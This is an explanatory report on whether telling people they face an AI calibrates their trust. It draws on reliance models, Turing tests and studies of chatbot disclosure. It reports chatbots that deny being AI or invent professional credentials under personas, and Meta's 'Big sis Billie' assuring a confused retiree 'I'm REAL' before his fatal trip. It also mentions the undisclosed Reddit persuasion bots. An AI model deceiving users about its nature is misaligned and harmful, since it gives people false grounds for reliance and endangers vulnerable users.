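# Does telling people they are talking to an AI calibrate their trust?

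## What disclosure is supposed to do, and what calibrated trust means

Chatbots and voice agents are programs that converse with people in text or speech. Companies use them to answer customers, sell goods, give advice and, with companion chatbots, maintain a personal relationship with the user. An identity disclosure tells a person that they are talking to an AI, not a human. It may be a banner above the chat window, a sentence at the start of a phone call, or a truthful answer when someone asks. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required the providers of most such systems (those who develop them or place them on the market) to build in a disclosure, and several US states have laws with a similar aim.

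The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains the purpose of the disclosure duty in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), written for companies and regulators. According to paragraph 28, disclosure should help people make informed decisions about the system's outputs, avoid over-relying on it, and calibrate their trust in the content and the interaction. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But paragraph 28 is a claim about human behaviour, so researchers can test it.

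The Commission attributes this purpose to Recital 132, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of the Act. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital opens with a simpler concern, "specific risks of impersonation or deception". Preventing deception and calibrating trust are separable aims. A truthful notice that people take in prevents deception almost by definition, because a caller who learns that the voice belongs to a machine no longer holds a false belief about it. Calibration also requires the caller's behaviour to change, and to change in the right cases. A disclosure rule could therefore work well against deception but poorly as an aid to judgement. Evidence that it fails as an aid to judgement would not, on its own, be a reason to let companies pass machines off as people.

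### Identity, fallibility and intent

Companies attach several kinds of notice to AI systems, each with different information. An identity disclosure is about what the user is talking to, as in the Commission's sample wording for a chat window, "You are interacting with an AI system". A disclaimer is about the system's potential for error. Guidewire, a software company, gives designers a default one: "AI can make mistakes. Verify important information and double check responses." It advises them to leave the disclaimer out where there is no genuine limitation or uncertainty to communicate.

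An intent disclosure tells people what the system has been instructed to achieve. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, wrote one for an experiment in which a chatbot argued for a government policy. One group read a card saying only that their partner was "an AI chatbot, not a person". Another group's card added "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would defend, and quoted its instructions, including the order to keep quiet about the attempt to persuade. Someone could fully understand the first card without knowing that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

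The notices overlap a little, since a disclaimer that mentions AI also reveals that the system is one. Older research on automation helps show what each notice leaves out. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed work on how pilots, plant operators and others come to trust machines, and sorted the information behind that trust into performance (what the system does, and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). An intent disclosure concerns purpose, while a disclaimer concerns performance, but so generally that the same sentence fits a system that errs once in a thousand answers and one that errs in every third.

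An identity disclosure supplies none of these directly. It tells listeners that they are talking to an AI, and they have to infer the rest from what they already believe about AI. Someone who thinks machines are better than clerks at tax rules may rely more on the advice after learning its source, while someone who thinks of chatbots as a cheap substitute for staff may rely less on the same advice. Irlenbusch (2026) comes to a similar view in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of experiments in economics, calling disclosure of the source "insufficient for calibration" because users learn who or what produced an output but not whether they should rely on it.

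### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose by it. With a chatbot, this means expecting good help when one cannot check the answers. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the chatbot says. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. A customer may think poorly of a company's chatbot but use its answer anyway because there is nobody else to ask.

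A survey in which people report less trust after seeing a label does not show that they acted any differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on the advice appropriately. A user may rate a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) likewise treats ratings of confidence and trust as insufficient, and calls for measuring objective performance and how well people recover from the system's errors.

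It is easier to ask people whether they trust a system than to observe whether they rely on it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used an automated classifier to sort 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which a user had replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user visibly asked for justification or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user carried on. But the transcripts do not show whether users checked the answer elsewhere, what they did after the conversation, or whether the answers they questioned were the wrong ones.

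Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both from earlier automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

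In the laboratory, researchers usually let participants answer a question alone, then show them the AI's answer and let them revise. The first answer helps distinguish people who followed the AI from people who would have given the same answer anyway. The measures in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) therefore count only the cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree. Over-reliance is the share of wrong AI answers to which people switch, and under-reliance is the share of right AI answers to which they do not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) states that people must both rely on advice when it is helpful and not rely on it when it is unhelpful. Simpler measures, such as how often people change their answer to match the AI's, don't show whether that reliance was appropriate. If a label makes people switch less often, they may be rejecting wrong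 answers or right ones.

In older work, Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. They use separate terms for how sharply trust rises and falls with capability (resolution) and for whether it follows particular functions and moments (specificity). This report uses calibration more broadly to cover all three, meaning the match between how far people rely on a system and how reliable it is, case by case.

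The broader sense is needed because trust can match a system's accuracy on average while the user still makes many errors. Suppose a user accepts 80% of the advice from a system that is right 80% of the time. If the user accepts advice at random, they will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones in every hundred cases.

### Why lower trust is not calibrated trust

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a user accepts a share *a* of all the AI's advice, with no regard to whether it is right, and otherwise falls back on his or her own judgement. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the user's own. Then

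accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)·q

The first term is the share of advice the user accepts multiplied by how often the AI is right, and the second is the share the user rejects multiplied by how often the user is right alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time (p = 0.8) and the user, guessing between two options, is right half the time (q = 0.5). At 90% acceptance, the user ends up right 0.72 + 0.05 = 77% of the time. If a label makes the user warier and cuts acceptance to 70%, accuracy falls six points to 0.56 + 0.15 = 71%.

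If the AI is instead a bad one, with p = 0.3, and everything else stays the same, the same cut in acceptance raises accuracy from 32% to 36%. In general, the change in accuracy is the change in *a* multiplied by (p − q). Blanket wariness therefore helps people when the system is worse than they are, harms them when it is better, and makes no difference when the two are equally good. The label is identical in all these cases, so users can't learn from it which case they are in.

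The good system also shows a problem with "avoid overreliance" as a goal. At 90% acceptance, the user makes 23 errors in a hundred answers, 18 of them from accepting a wrong answer. By the usual definition, this user's main fault is over-reliance, yet the user would do better to accept more, since accepting everything would reduce the errors to 20. After the label, over-reliance goes down, as the Commission hopes, and errors from accepting wrong answers fall from 18 to 14. But errors from the user's own judgement rise from 5 to 15.

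In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that people working with an AI in published experiments did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too seldom, yet most of their losses came from following it when it was wrong. To resolve this contradiction, they split the loss in two. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information as the real person and weighs it correctly. They then require this ideal decision-maker to side with the AI as often as the real person does when the person's own answer differs from the AI's. Reliance loss is how much worse the ideal decision-maker does under this constraint, and it comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the remaining gap between the constrained ideal and the real person, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong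 cases.

A user who discriminates between right and wrong answers can be much more accurate than one who accepts the same share of advice indiscriminately. Suppose a user of the good AI (p = 0.8) accepts 90% of its right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones. Out of every hundred questions, the user accepts 72 right answers. The user rejects the other 8 right answers and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, then answers those 22 questions alone and gets half of them right. Accuracy is 72 + 11 = 83%, better than the AI by itself. This user accepts 78% of the advice, and an indiscriminate user who accepted the same share would be right about 73% of the time. Becoming uniformly more or less wary can't close that gap, because an indiscriminate user does best by accepting everything, which gives 80%.

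The 83% figure assumes that the user's own judgement is right half the time, whether or not the AI is right. This assumption will often be wrong, because questions that are hard for the AI may be hard for the person too. If the selective user's own judgement is still right half the time overall, but only a quarter of the time on questions the AI gets wrong, their accuracy with the AI falls to exactly 80%, the same as the AI alone.

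*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a theoretical model of a related problem, in which people treat the AI's recommendation as independent of their own information even when both draw on the same evidence. In the model, people benefit from the advice when the overlap is low. When the overlap is high, this mistake does so much harm that either the human alone or the AI alone always does better than the assisted human.

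Two people who accept an AI's recommendations equally often can differ widely in how well they rely on it. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) calculate how widely in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Their task was a yes-or-no decision on loan applications, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right decision. If the AI is right 66.7% of the time and a person follows it 66.7% of the time, final accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person overrides. In a pilot study with 121 participants, they also showed people the profit or loss the system predicted for each choice. People tended to follow the AI more, especially where it was wrong. These findings are preliminary, and showing profit forecasts is different from telling people they are talking to an AI, but they are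 a reason not to assume that more information about a system improves reliance on it.

### The argument for disclosure in four steps

For an identity disclosure to calibrate trust, four things have to be true.

1. Without the notice, people would not know that they are talking to an AI. The Act exempts interactions whose artificial nature is obvious, and the Commission reads the exemption narrowly on the ground that people find it increasingly hard to tell. Where people know already, a notice gives them nothing to act on.

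2. The notice is truthful, and people notice it and remember it. A chatbot may claim to be human when a user asks, and a truthful banner may go unread. The Commission itself warns of "banner blindness", the habit of looking past a message that is always there.

3. Knowing changes reliance. People may register that the partner is a machine and then take its advice, or refuse it, just as they would have done before.

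4. The change tracks the system's reliability. People must become more careful where the system is weak and must not become equally careful where it is strong.

Evidence for the third step is easy to mistake for evidence for the fourth. Several experiments measure a disclosure penalty, which is the fall in purchases, cooperation or ratings that follows disclosure when the conversation is otherwise the same. A penalty shows that the notice changed behaviour. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how good the offer, service or advice was, and many experiments do not measure that.

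The fourth step also seems the least likely, because an identity notice is the same on every answer and so cannot mark out the wrong ones. It could still help indirectly. It might prompt people to look harder, and if they can recognise a mistake when they look, they will reject more wrong answers than right ones. Or it might remind them what AI systems do well and badly, so that they check a legal citation but accept a summary without checking it. The first route requires the skill to spot errors, and the second requires an accurate picture of the system's weaknesses. The notice provides neither, and a user who has neither will be equally wary of every answer, as in the formula above.

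The sections that follow test these steps, starting with whether people need the notice at all.

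## Whether people already know they are talking to an AI

People who open the ChatGPT app know they are talking to an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that until recently this was the usual case, because people went to a particular website or bought a smart speaker in order to use an AI. Companies now connect the same models to phone lines and messaging services, where people have long expected a human. Someone who calls a helpdesk has no screen on which the company could show a label, and must judge by the voice alone. Helpdesk chats, social media replies and messages that an AI agent sends on its owner's behalf can be just as unclear.

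Sometimes it is obvious that the partner is an AI, and the AI Act exempts such cases from its disclosure requirement. In one UK persuasion experiment, 98–99% of participants recognised the chatbot even without a label. In other experiments, a much smaller share did.

### Conversations in text

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then tries to pick out the person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this game with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Participants took turns as interrogator and as the human partner. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the median game had eight messages. If interrogators cannot tell the two apart, they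 will pick the machine about half the time.

Over 1,023 games, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. They were not simply guessing, because they picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time. In a further experiment with 205 people and a fixed time of 15 minutes, interrogators picked GPT-5 in 59% of games and LLaMa again in 56%.

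The winning models were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When the researchers gave the models only some background about the game and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa 38%. An ordinary company chatbot is not told to pass as a person, so it is probably easier to spot than the winning models were. But the interrogators knew that one partner was a machine, and their only task was to find it. A customer trying to change a delivery date has less reason to wonder whether they are talking to a machine. It is unclear which difference matters more.

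Most interrogators made small talk, and 19% asked outright whether the partner was human. The few who typed nonsense or told the partner to ignore its previous instructions were right most often. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted success.

Outside the laboratory, people usually talk to one partner and have no real person to compare it with. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test that is closer to this situation. After talking to a single partner for five minutes, participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans.

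People who aren't trying to work out whether they are talking to an AI can also mistake much simpler systems for humans. HeartBot was a chatbot that taught women about heart attacks by text message, using replies its designers had written by hand. Its first message gave its name but did not mention AI. Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human* that 31 of 92 users (34%) thought they had texted a human. Previous chatbot use made no significant difference. The researchers asked four to six weeks after the conversation and offered no "not sure" option, so some of the 31 may have remembered it poorly and guessed. Still, the women had clues that it was a chatbot, since its name ended in "Bot" and research staff had given them a number for talking to it.

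### Voice and video

Speech has been harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers talking to nine speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They put the recordings into an online game alongside conversations between people. Players judged the machines to be human 7–31% of the time, depending on the system, and the real people to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The machines kept track of the conversation nearly as well as people did, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

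Players heard short recordings of someone else's conversation, so they could not ask their own questions. The researchers also evened out the pauses between speakers, which removed a useful clue. Players who knew AI well were right 79% of the time, and those who knew it least 64%, so experience may help more with voices than it did in Jones and Bergen's text chats.

People recognised an AI even faster on live video. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) put 200 people into video calls with AI avatars instructed to present themselves as human, without warning the participants. Afterwards, 80.5% reported realising within ten seconds that their partner was an AI, and only 1% said they never did. The researchers asked how long it took to realise the partner was an AI, which revealed the answer and may have produced some hindsight bias. Many of the clues people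 mentioned, such as odd movements and badly synchronised lips, are also missing from a phone call. The avatars took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people talking face to face, but faster systems will remove that clue too.

The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a Brisbane radio host who took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung about property, was an AI. This is a single anecdote, but a caller can ask for a good deal of information in several minutes, so a disclosure at the start of such a call is useful even if the listener would have worked it out by the end.

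### Undisclosed bots on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 undisclosed AI-written replies on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Some of the AI replies were in the voice of an invented person, such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some replies, one AI model guessed the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the member who had posted the opinion, based on their earlier posts, and another used the guesses to write the argument. The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI content.

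The researchers told the moderators about the AI accounts in March 2025, and the moderators told the members on 26 April. By then the accounts had collected more than a hundred deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that members had never raised the concern that AI might have written the replies. Some readers may have suspected it and kept quiet, particularly as the forum forbids members to accuse each other of arguing in bad faith. But most members probably had no reason to look for AI, because the rules banned it.

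Members and moderators were angry. The moderators complained to the university about the deception and the lack of consent, and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit said it would take legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The anger is good evidence that people want to know who is arguing with them, which supports disclosure as a protection against deception. We can infer little about calibration from it, because nobody measured whether the members who had awarded deltas returned to their old opinions after learning who had persuaded them.

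### When a label can change reliance

These results can be put into a simple formula. Let *h* be the chance, in the user's mind, that an unlabelled partner is human. Let R_H be the user's reliance on a partner they are sure is human, and R_A their reliance on one they are sure is an AI. Without a label,

reliance = h·R_H + (1 − h)·R_A

If the user reads the label and believes it, reliance becomes R_A. The label therefore lowers reliance by

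h × (R_H − R_A)

Suppose people follow 60% of a human's advice and 50% of an AI's. If they were already 98% sure that their partner was an AI, then *h*, the probability they gave to the partner being human, is 0.02 and the label lowers reliance by 0.2 percentage points. If they were only 30% sure, *h* is 0.7 and the label lowers reliance by 7 points. If they rely more on AI than on people, the label raises reliance.

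The table applies the same ten-point gap to the experiments above, with *h* as the share of people who believed the partner was human. The gap is only an illustration; none of these experiments measured it.

| Setting | Judged the AI to be human | Effect of a label on reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Live video call, by the end (Barrington and colleagues) | 1% | 0.1 points |
| Recorded speech (Li and colleagues) | 7–31% | 0.7–3.1 points |
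| Health chatbot by text message (Suzuki and colleagues) | 34% | 3.4 points |
| Five-minute text chat with GPT-4 (Jones and colleagues) | 54% | 5.4 points |

So an experiment can find that a label has no effect because the participants already knew they were talking to an AI, even if they care about the difference. Experiments can also overestimate a label's effect. Some tell one group that the partner is human and another that it is an AI, and so measure the whole gap between R_H and R_A. A real label usually has a smaller effect, since many people would have suspected an AI anyway.

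Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* that the right comparison for a labelling policy is a message with no label. They showed Americans AI-written messages about public policy. Without a label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. With an AI label, 95% thought an AI had written it. The label therefore gave many readers new information, though they were reading a message and not having a conversation.

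The formula can be wrong when it uses averages. Suppose a third of users take the bot for a person and would rely on it 30 points less if they knew, while the other two thirds already know and would rely on a human just as much. The average *h* is one third and the average gap is 10 points, so the formula gives an effect of 3.3 points. The true effect is 10 points, because the mistaken users are the same ones whose reliance would change. The formula also leaves out the effect of reminding people of something they know but had stopped thinking about, and the resentment of people who find out late.

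### What people infer about unlabelled partners

Labels also change what people think of unlabelled partners. If a hundred conversations are split evenly between humans and AIs and forty of the AIs are labelled, only ten of the sixty unlabelled partners are AIs. The chance that an unlabelled partner is an AI therefore falls from 50% to 17%, and a user who reasons correctly should rely more on unlabelled partners.

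With the same figures of 60% and 50%, reliance on every partner was 55% before the labels. Afterwards it is 50% for the forty labelled AIs and about 58% for everyone else, so the average over all hundred conversations is still 55%. The labels have shifted reliance from the labelled AIs to the humans and the ten unlabelled AIs. This benefits the humans, but also anyone running an undisclosed bot. A user who assumes that every unlabelled partner is human relies on the ten undisclosed bots even more, as much as on a person.

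Researchers have observed this kind of spillover with posts and images. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an "implied truth effect": when a platform puts credibility warnings on only some content, people find the rest more credible, even after researchers explain how the labelling works. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AI labels on pictures made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images, as intended. But the labels also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled images.

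Contrast also matters for written profiles. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A label may therefore reduce trust in a chatbot more where some of its competitors are human than where everyone uses AI. These experiments all used posts, pictures or profiles, so it is still unclear whether callers and chat users draw similar conclusions about unlabelled partners.

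People already mistake humans for AI quite often. In the GPT-4 test, participants took a third of the humans for machines. In *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, 4,100 Americans listened to recorded scam calls and recognised the human callers as human only 24–46% of the time. They recognised the most convincing AI voice as an AI 66% of the time, but they suspected human callers so readily that this is weak evidence of skill.

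Suspicion also seems to be growing. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game in which players judge whether a voice clip is real or fake. Players spotted fakes about as well as before (71%, down from 73%), but judged only 64% of the genuine recordings to be real, down from 73%. The two rounds had different players and clips, so growing suspicion may not explain the whole fall. The players, like the participants in the Turing tests, were also looking for fakes, and people in everyday conversations are probably less wary.

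In principle, labels could make it safer to assume that an unlabelled voice belongs to a person, but how much safer depends on how many AIs remain unlabelled. If ten of the fifty AIs in the example above had been labelled, the chance that an unlabelled partner was an AI would have fallen only from 50% to 44%.

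## Whether the AI tells the truth about what it is

An identity disclosure can be a label in the interface, a mark of origin hidden in the content, or the chatbot's own answer when people ask. Different parties control these disclosures, and each type can fail for its own reasons.

### Labels, marks of origin and answers

The deployer, the company that puts a chatbot to use, decides whether to show a label and how prominent to make it. Labels are easy to add, but they are separate from the model. A company that runs one model on its website, in a chat widget and on a phone line may forget the label on one of them, and a fraudster will leave it off.

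Companies can also print the label very small. Gausen and colleagues, who compare the three methods, reproduce screens from Anthropic's assistant Claude and the companion chatbot service Character.AI that show the label in small type. They suggest that the design may be deliberate, since small print preserves the illusion for users who want it and still technically meets a transparency requirement.

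The banner blindness that the Commission warns of probably does little harm to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day, because they learned what it is on the first day. It does more harm in a messaging app where people and chatbots share an inbox. Users there need the label to tell whether a new contact is a person or a chatbot, but they are used to skipping small type.

Marks of origin include watermarks, which are patterns in text or sound that software can detect but people cannot, and signed records that travel with a file. The company that makes the model has to add the mark, and the platform that carries the content has to check for it and show the result. If the platform does nothing, users have to know that a detection tool exists, get it and interpret its output. Compressing or converting a file can also damage a watermark, and checking streaming audio quickly and cheaply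 during a live call remains difficult. Marks of origin are therefore more useful to someone investigating a call afterwards than to the person on it.

Gausen and colleagues argue for the remaining method, in which the chatbot states that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. This works over the phone as well as on a screen, and a deployer cannot remove it as easily as a banner if the model's maker has trained it in. It also allows role-play and lets the user decide when to step out of the fiction. Under their proposal, a chatbot may stay in character when asked "Are you my girlfriend?", because that is a question about its role, but must answer truthfully when asked "Are you a human?"

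### What chatbots answer when people ask

Gausen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also tested how close existing models came to this standard. They wrote 20 versions of the identity question and 35 system prompts, the standing instructions a deployer gives a model, which users normally don't see. Some prompts described a plain helpful assistant, others added a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, and the rest told the model to keep up the persona or conceal that it was an AI.

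The researchers asked every question ten times under every prompt, for 20 × 35 × 10 = 7,000 text cases per model. They tested six models in text: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3, DeepSeek's V3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, Alibaba's Qwen3 Next, and EVI from the voice company Hume. GPT-4o and EVI also accept speech, so the researchers had six synthetic voices read them the questions, which raised the number of cases to 42,000.

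GPT-4o then sorted the answers into three groups, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Explicit disclosures state plainly that the speaker is an AI, ambiguous answers dodge the question (one called it "kinda deep for me"), and non-disclosures claim to be human or deny being an AI. Only explicit disclosures counted towards the disclosure rate, so a low rate can reflect evasion as well as lying.

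Without a persona, most of the models disclosed that they were AI nearly 100% of the time, though EVI's rate was well below the rest. With a simple persona, the rate fell below 50% for most of the text models, and a longer character description could lower it further. This is worrying because adding a persona is so ordinary. A company that names its helpdesk bot Jane, with no wish to deceive anyone, may make it less likely to admit that it is an AI.

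GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in voice than in text, while EVI did so more often in voice in some cases and less often in others. A company that has tested its chatbot only in text therefore does not know how the same model will answer on the phone.

Each trial in that test was a single English question, written by the researchers, with no conversation before it. The same institute's *RealityTest* (2026) addresses these gaps with newer models. It collected 3,152 typed or spoken questions in five languages from 784 people in 49 countries, by describing a situation and asking what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. It then put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each in a role such as a bank's customer service agent or an AI companion.

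Disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92% in text and from 10% to 57% in speech. GPT-4o disclosed in 13% of cases and OpenAI's later GPT-5.1 in 86%, so a model's maker can probably change the rate greatly through training. But newer models do not always disclose more often. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, 92%, while the company's larger and more recent Opus 4.6 disclosed in 66% of cases. By December 2026 all these models were at least several months old, so their rates are a poor guide to any particular product on sale now.

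The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model. Wording accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure in text and 37% in speech, compared with 18% and 10% for the model. Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI less than half the time in response to some phrasings. Two customers who call the same helpdesk and ask the same question in slightly different words may get different answers. A long conversation beforehand could raise or lower the disclosure rate, depending on the model and the subject.

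In both tests, deployers' instructions could suppress most disclosure, even in models that otherwise disclosed often. Gausen and colleagues tried adding a line to the system prompt requiring disclosure, but it did not work reliably against contrary instructions. They conclude that model makers need to build disclosure into their models. Model makers could reward honest answers about identity during training, or add a filter that detects questions about identity and blocks evasive replies. But training may teach a model to say "As an AI" at every turn, which would spoil role-play, and users may find ways around a filter.

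### Chatbots that play experts

A false claim to be human harms calibration most when it comes with false qualifications. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, tested sixteen models with publicly available weights. Each model answered as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner, a classical musician and a plain AI assistant, and also with no persona. Diep asked four questions about the source and limits of the model's knowledge, beginning with how it had acquired that knowledge. Every combination was run in 50 conversations, for 19,200 answers in total.

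Models acknowledged being an AI in 99.8–99.9% of answers without a professional persona and in 36.2% of answers with one. Some instead described going to medical school, completing a surgical residency and operating for years. The rate ranged from 60.1% for the financial adviser to 24.0% for the neurosurgeon, and on the opening question the neurosurgeon acknowledged being an AI only 3.8% of the time. The profession may not explain these differences, because the prompts also varied in other details, such as the neurosurgeon's claimed 25 years of experience at top medical centres.

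Diep did not directly ask the models whether they were AIs, so an answer that left this out was not necessarily a lie. The system prompts had also told the models that they were experienced professionals. But a patient is more likely to ask a doctor about their training than whether they are a machine, and a model that invents a residency gives the patient a false reason to rely on its advice. Diep measured only what the models wrote, so it is unknown how much more people would rely on a model that made this claim.

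Adding the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's prompt raised disclosure from 22.7% to 66.6% without removing the persona. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The specific sentence's effect varied widely across models, from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 89.5. Deployers who want the AI to be honest can use it, but should check its effect on their model.

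### What AI companies require

Apart from the EU's duty to disclose when asked, most rules on this point are ones AI companies set for themselves. Anthropic has one rule for its model and another for its customers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, forbids Claude to deny being an AI to a user who "sincerely wants to know", even while playing another AI persona (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*). The word "sincerely" excludes a user who has asked Claude to play a detective and then, as part of the game, asks the detective whether he is human.

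Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires companies that build on Claude to disclose that any chatbot or agent dealing directly with consumers is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. The policy also forbids using a fake persona to convince people that they are talking to a human, except in clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction. Anthropic can suspend customers who break the policy.

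OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the October 2026 version defines honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, lists an OpenAI rule against claiming to be human when "directly and sincerely asked".

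A persona, which usually comes from the deployer, can still stop an AI from telling users what it is. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules above deployers' instructions, and deployers' instructions above users' requests. A deployer's persona therefore cannot override honesty about identity if that honesty is a fixed rule, but it can if honesty is only a default that deployers can change. Users cannot see the deployer's instructions, so they cannot tell when this has happened. The *Model Spec* also acknowledged that OpenAI's models did not yet fully follow it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

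*RealityTest* counts evasive answers as failures, while the Anthropic rule that Mowshowitz quotes forbids denial and deception. The 66% rate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't prove that the rule fails a third of the time, since a model could score well below 100% without ever denying that it is an AI. But a user who asks and gets an evasive answer still doesn't know whether they are talking to one.

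### When the label and the chatbot disagree

Meta's rules were looser. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025), a Reuters report from August, described an internal policy document of more than 200 pages on what Meta's chatbots could say. The document did not restrict the chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users.

The article is mainly about Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey. He had had a stroke, had begun having bouts of confusion and was waiting for a dementia screening. He came across "Big sis Billie", a persona that Meta itself had created, on Facebook Messenger. It flirted with him, proposed a meeting and gave him an address in New York and a door code. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it replied "I'm REAL". On 25 March 2025 he set off in the dark to catch a train to New York, fell, and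 injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

The chat had two AI disclosures, which a regulator checking only for labels would have found. A notice at the top said that AI generated the messages and that some might be inaccurate or inappropriate, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared under Billie's name in smaller type. Next to the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic.

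Someone who notices both an "AI" label and a claim to be real has good reason to believe the label, because a company may gain by passing a machine off as a person but hardly ever gains from the reverse. To reach that conclusion, Wongbandue would have had to notice two small letters, know what they meant, and trust them over someone who seemed fond of him. The false answer was much easier to take in because it responded to the question he had just asked, in the conversation he was following, while the label had stayed the same throughout.

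His daughter told Horwitz that without the words "I am real" he would probably not have believed that someone was waiting for him in New York. That is a grieving relative's judgement of one man with an impairment, and nobody can establish what he would have done. But he had doubts and asked about them, and disclosure on request requires nothing more of a user. Meta ran the platform and had designed the persona, so no outside deployer had tampered with the model.

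Wongbandue's question was sincere, so a chatbot that follows Anthropic's rule would have had to tell him the truth. A company might defend "I'm real" as something the character says within a story, and "Are you real?" is vaguer than "Are you a human?" Gausen and colleagues do not list it among their examples of either kind of question. But according to Horwitz, Wongbandue never expressed any wish for romantic role-play, and he was planning an actual journey. Four months after his death, Reuters found that Billie and other Meta personas were still assuring users that they were real.

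### People who never ask

Disclosure on request cannot help people who don't suspect they are talking to an AI, because they won't ask. Gausen and colleagues concede this and give the example of scammers who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom.

Even people who suspect they are talking to an AI often don't ask. In a survey for *RealityTest*, 62.6% of 503 people in the UK said they had at some time been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. When the researchers in the main study told participants to find out, participants asked directly in only 31% of replies. In others, they asked personal questions, such as whether the partner was married, or set a test, such as a video call. In 37% of replies, they did not probe at all. Some wanted to check by other means, and some would have ended the conversation.

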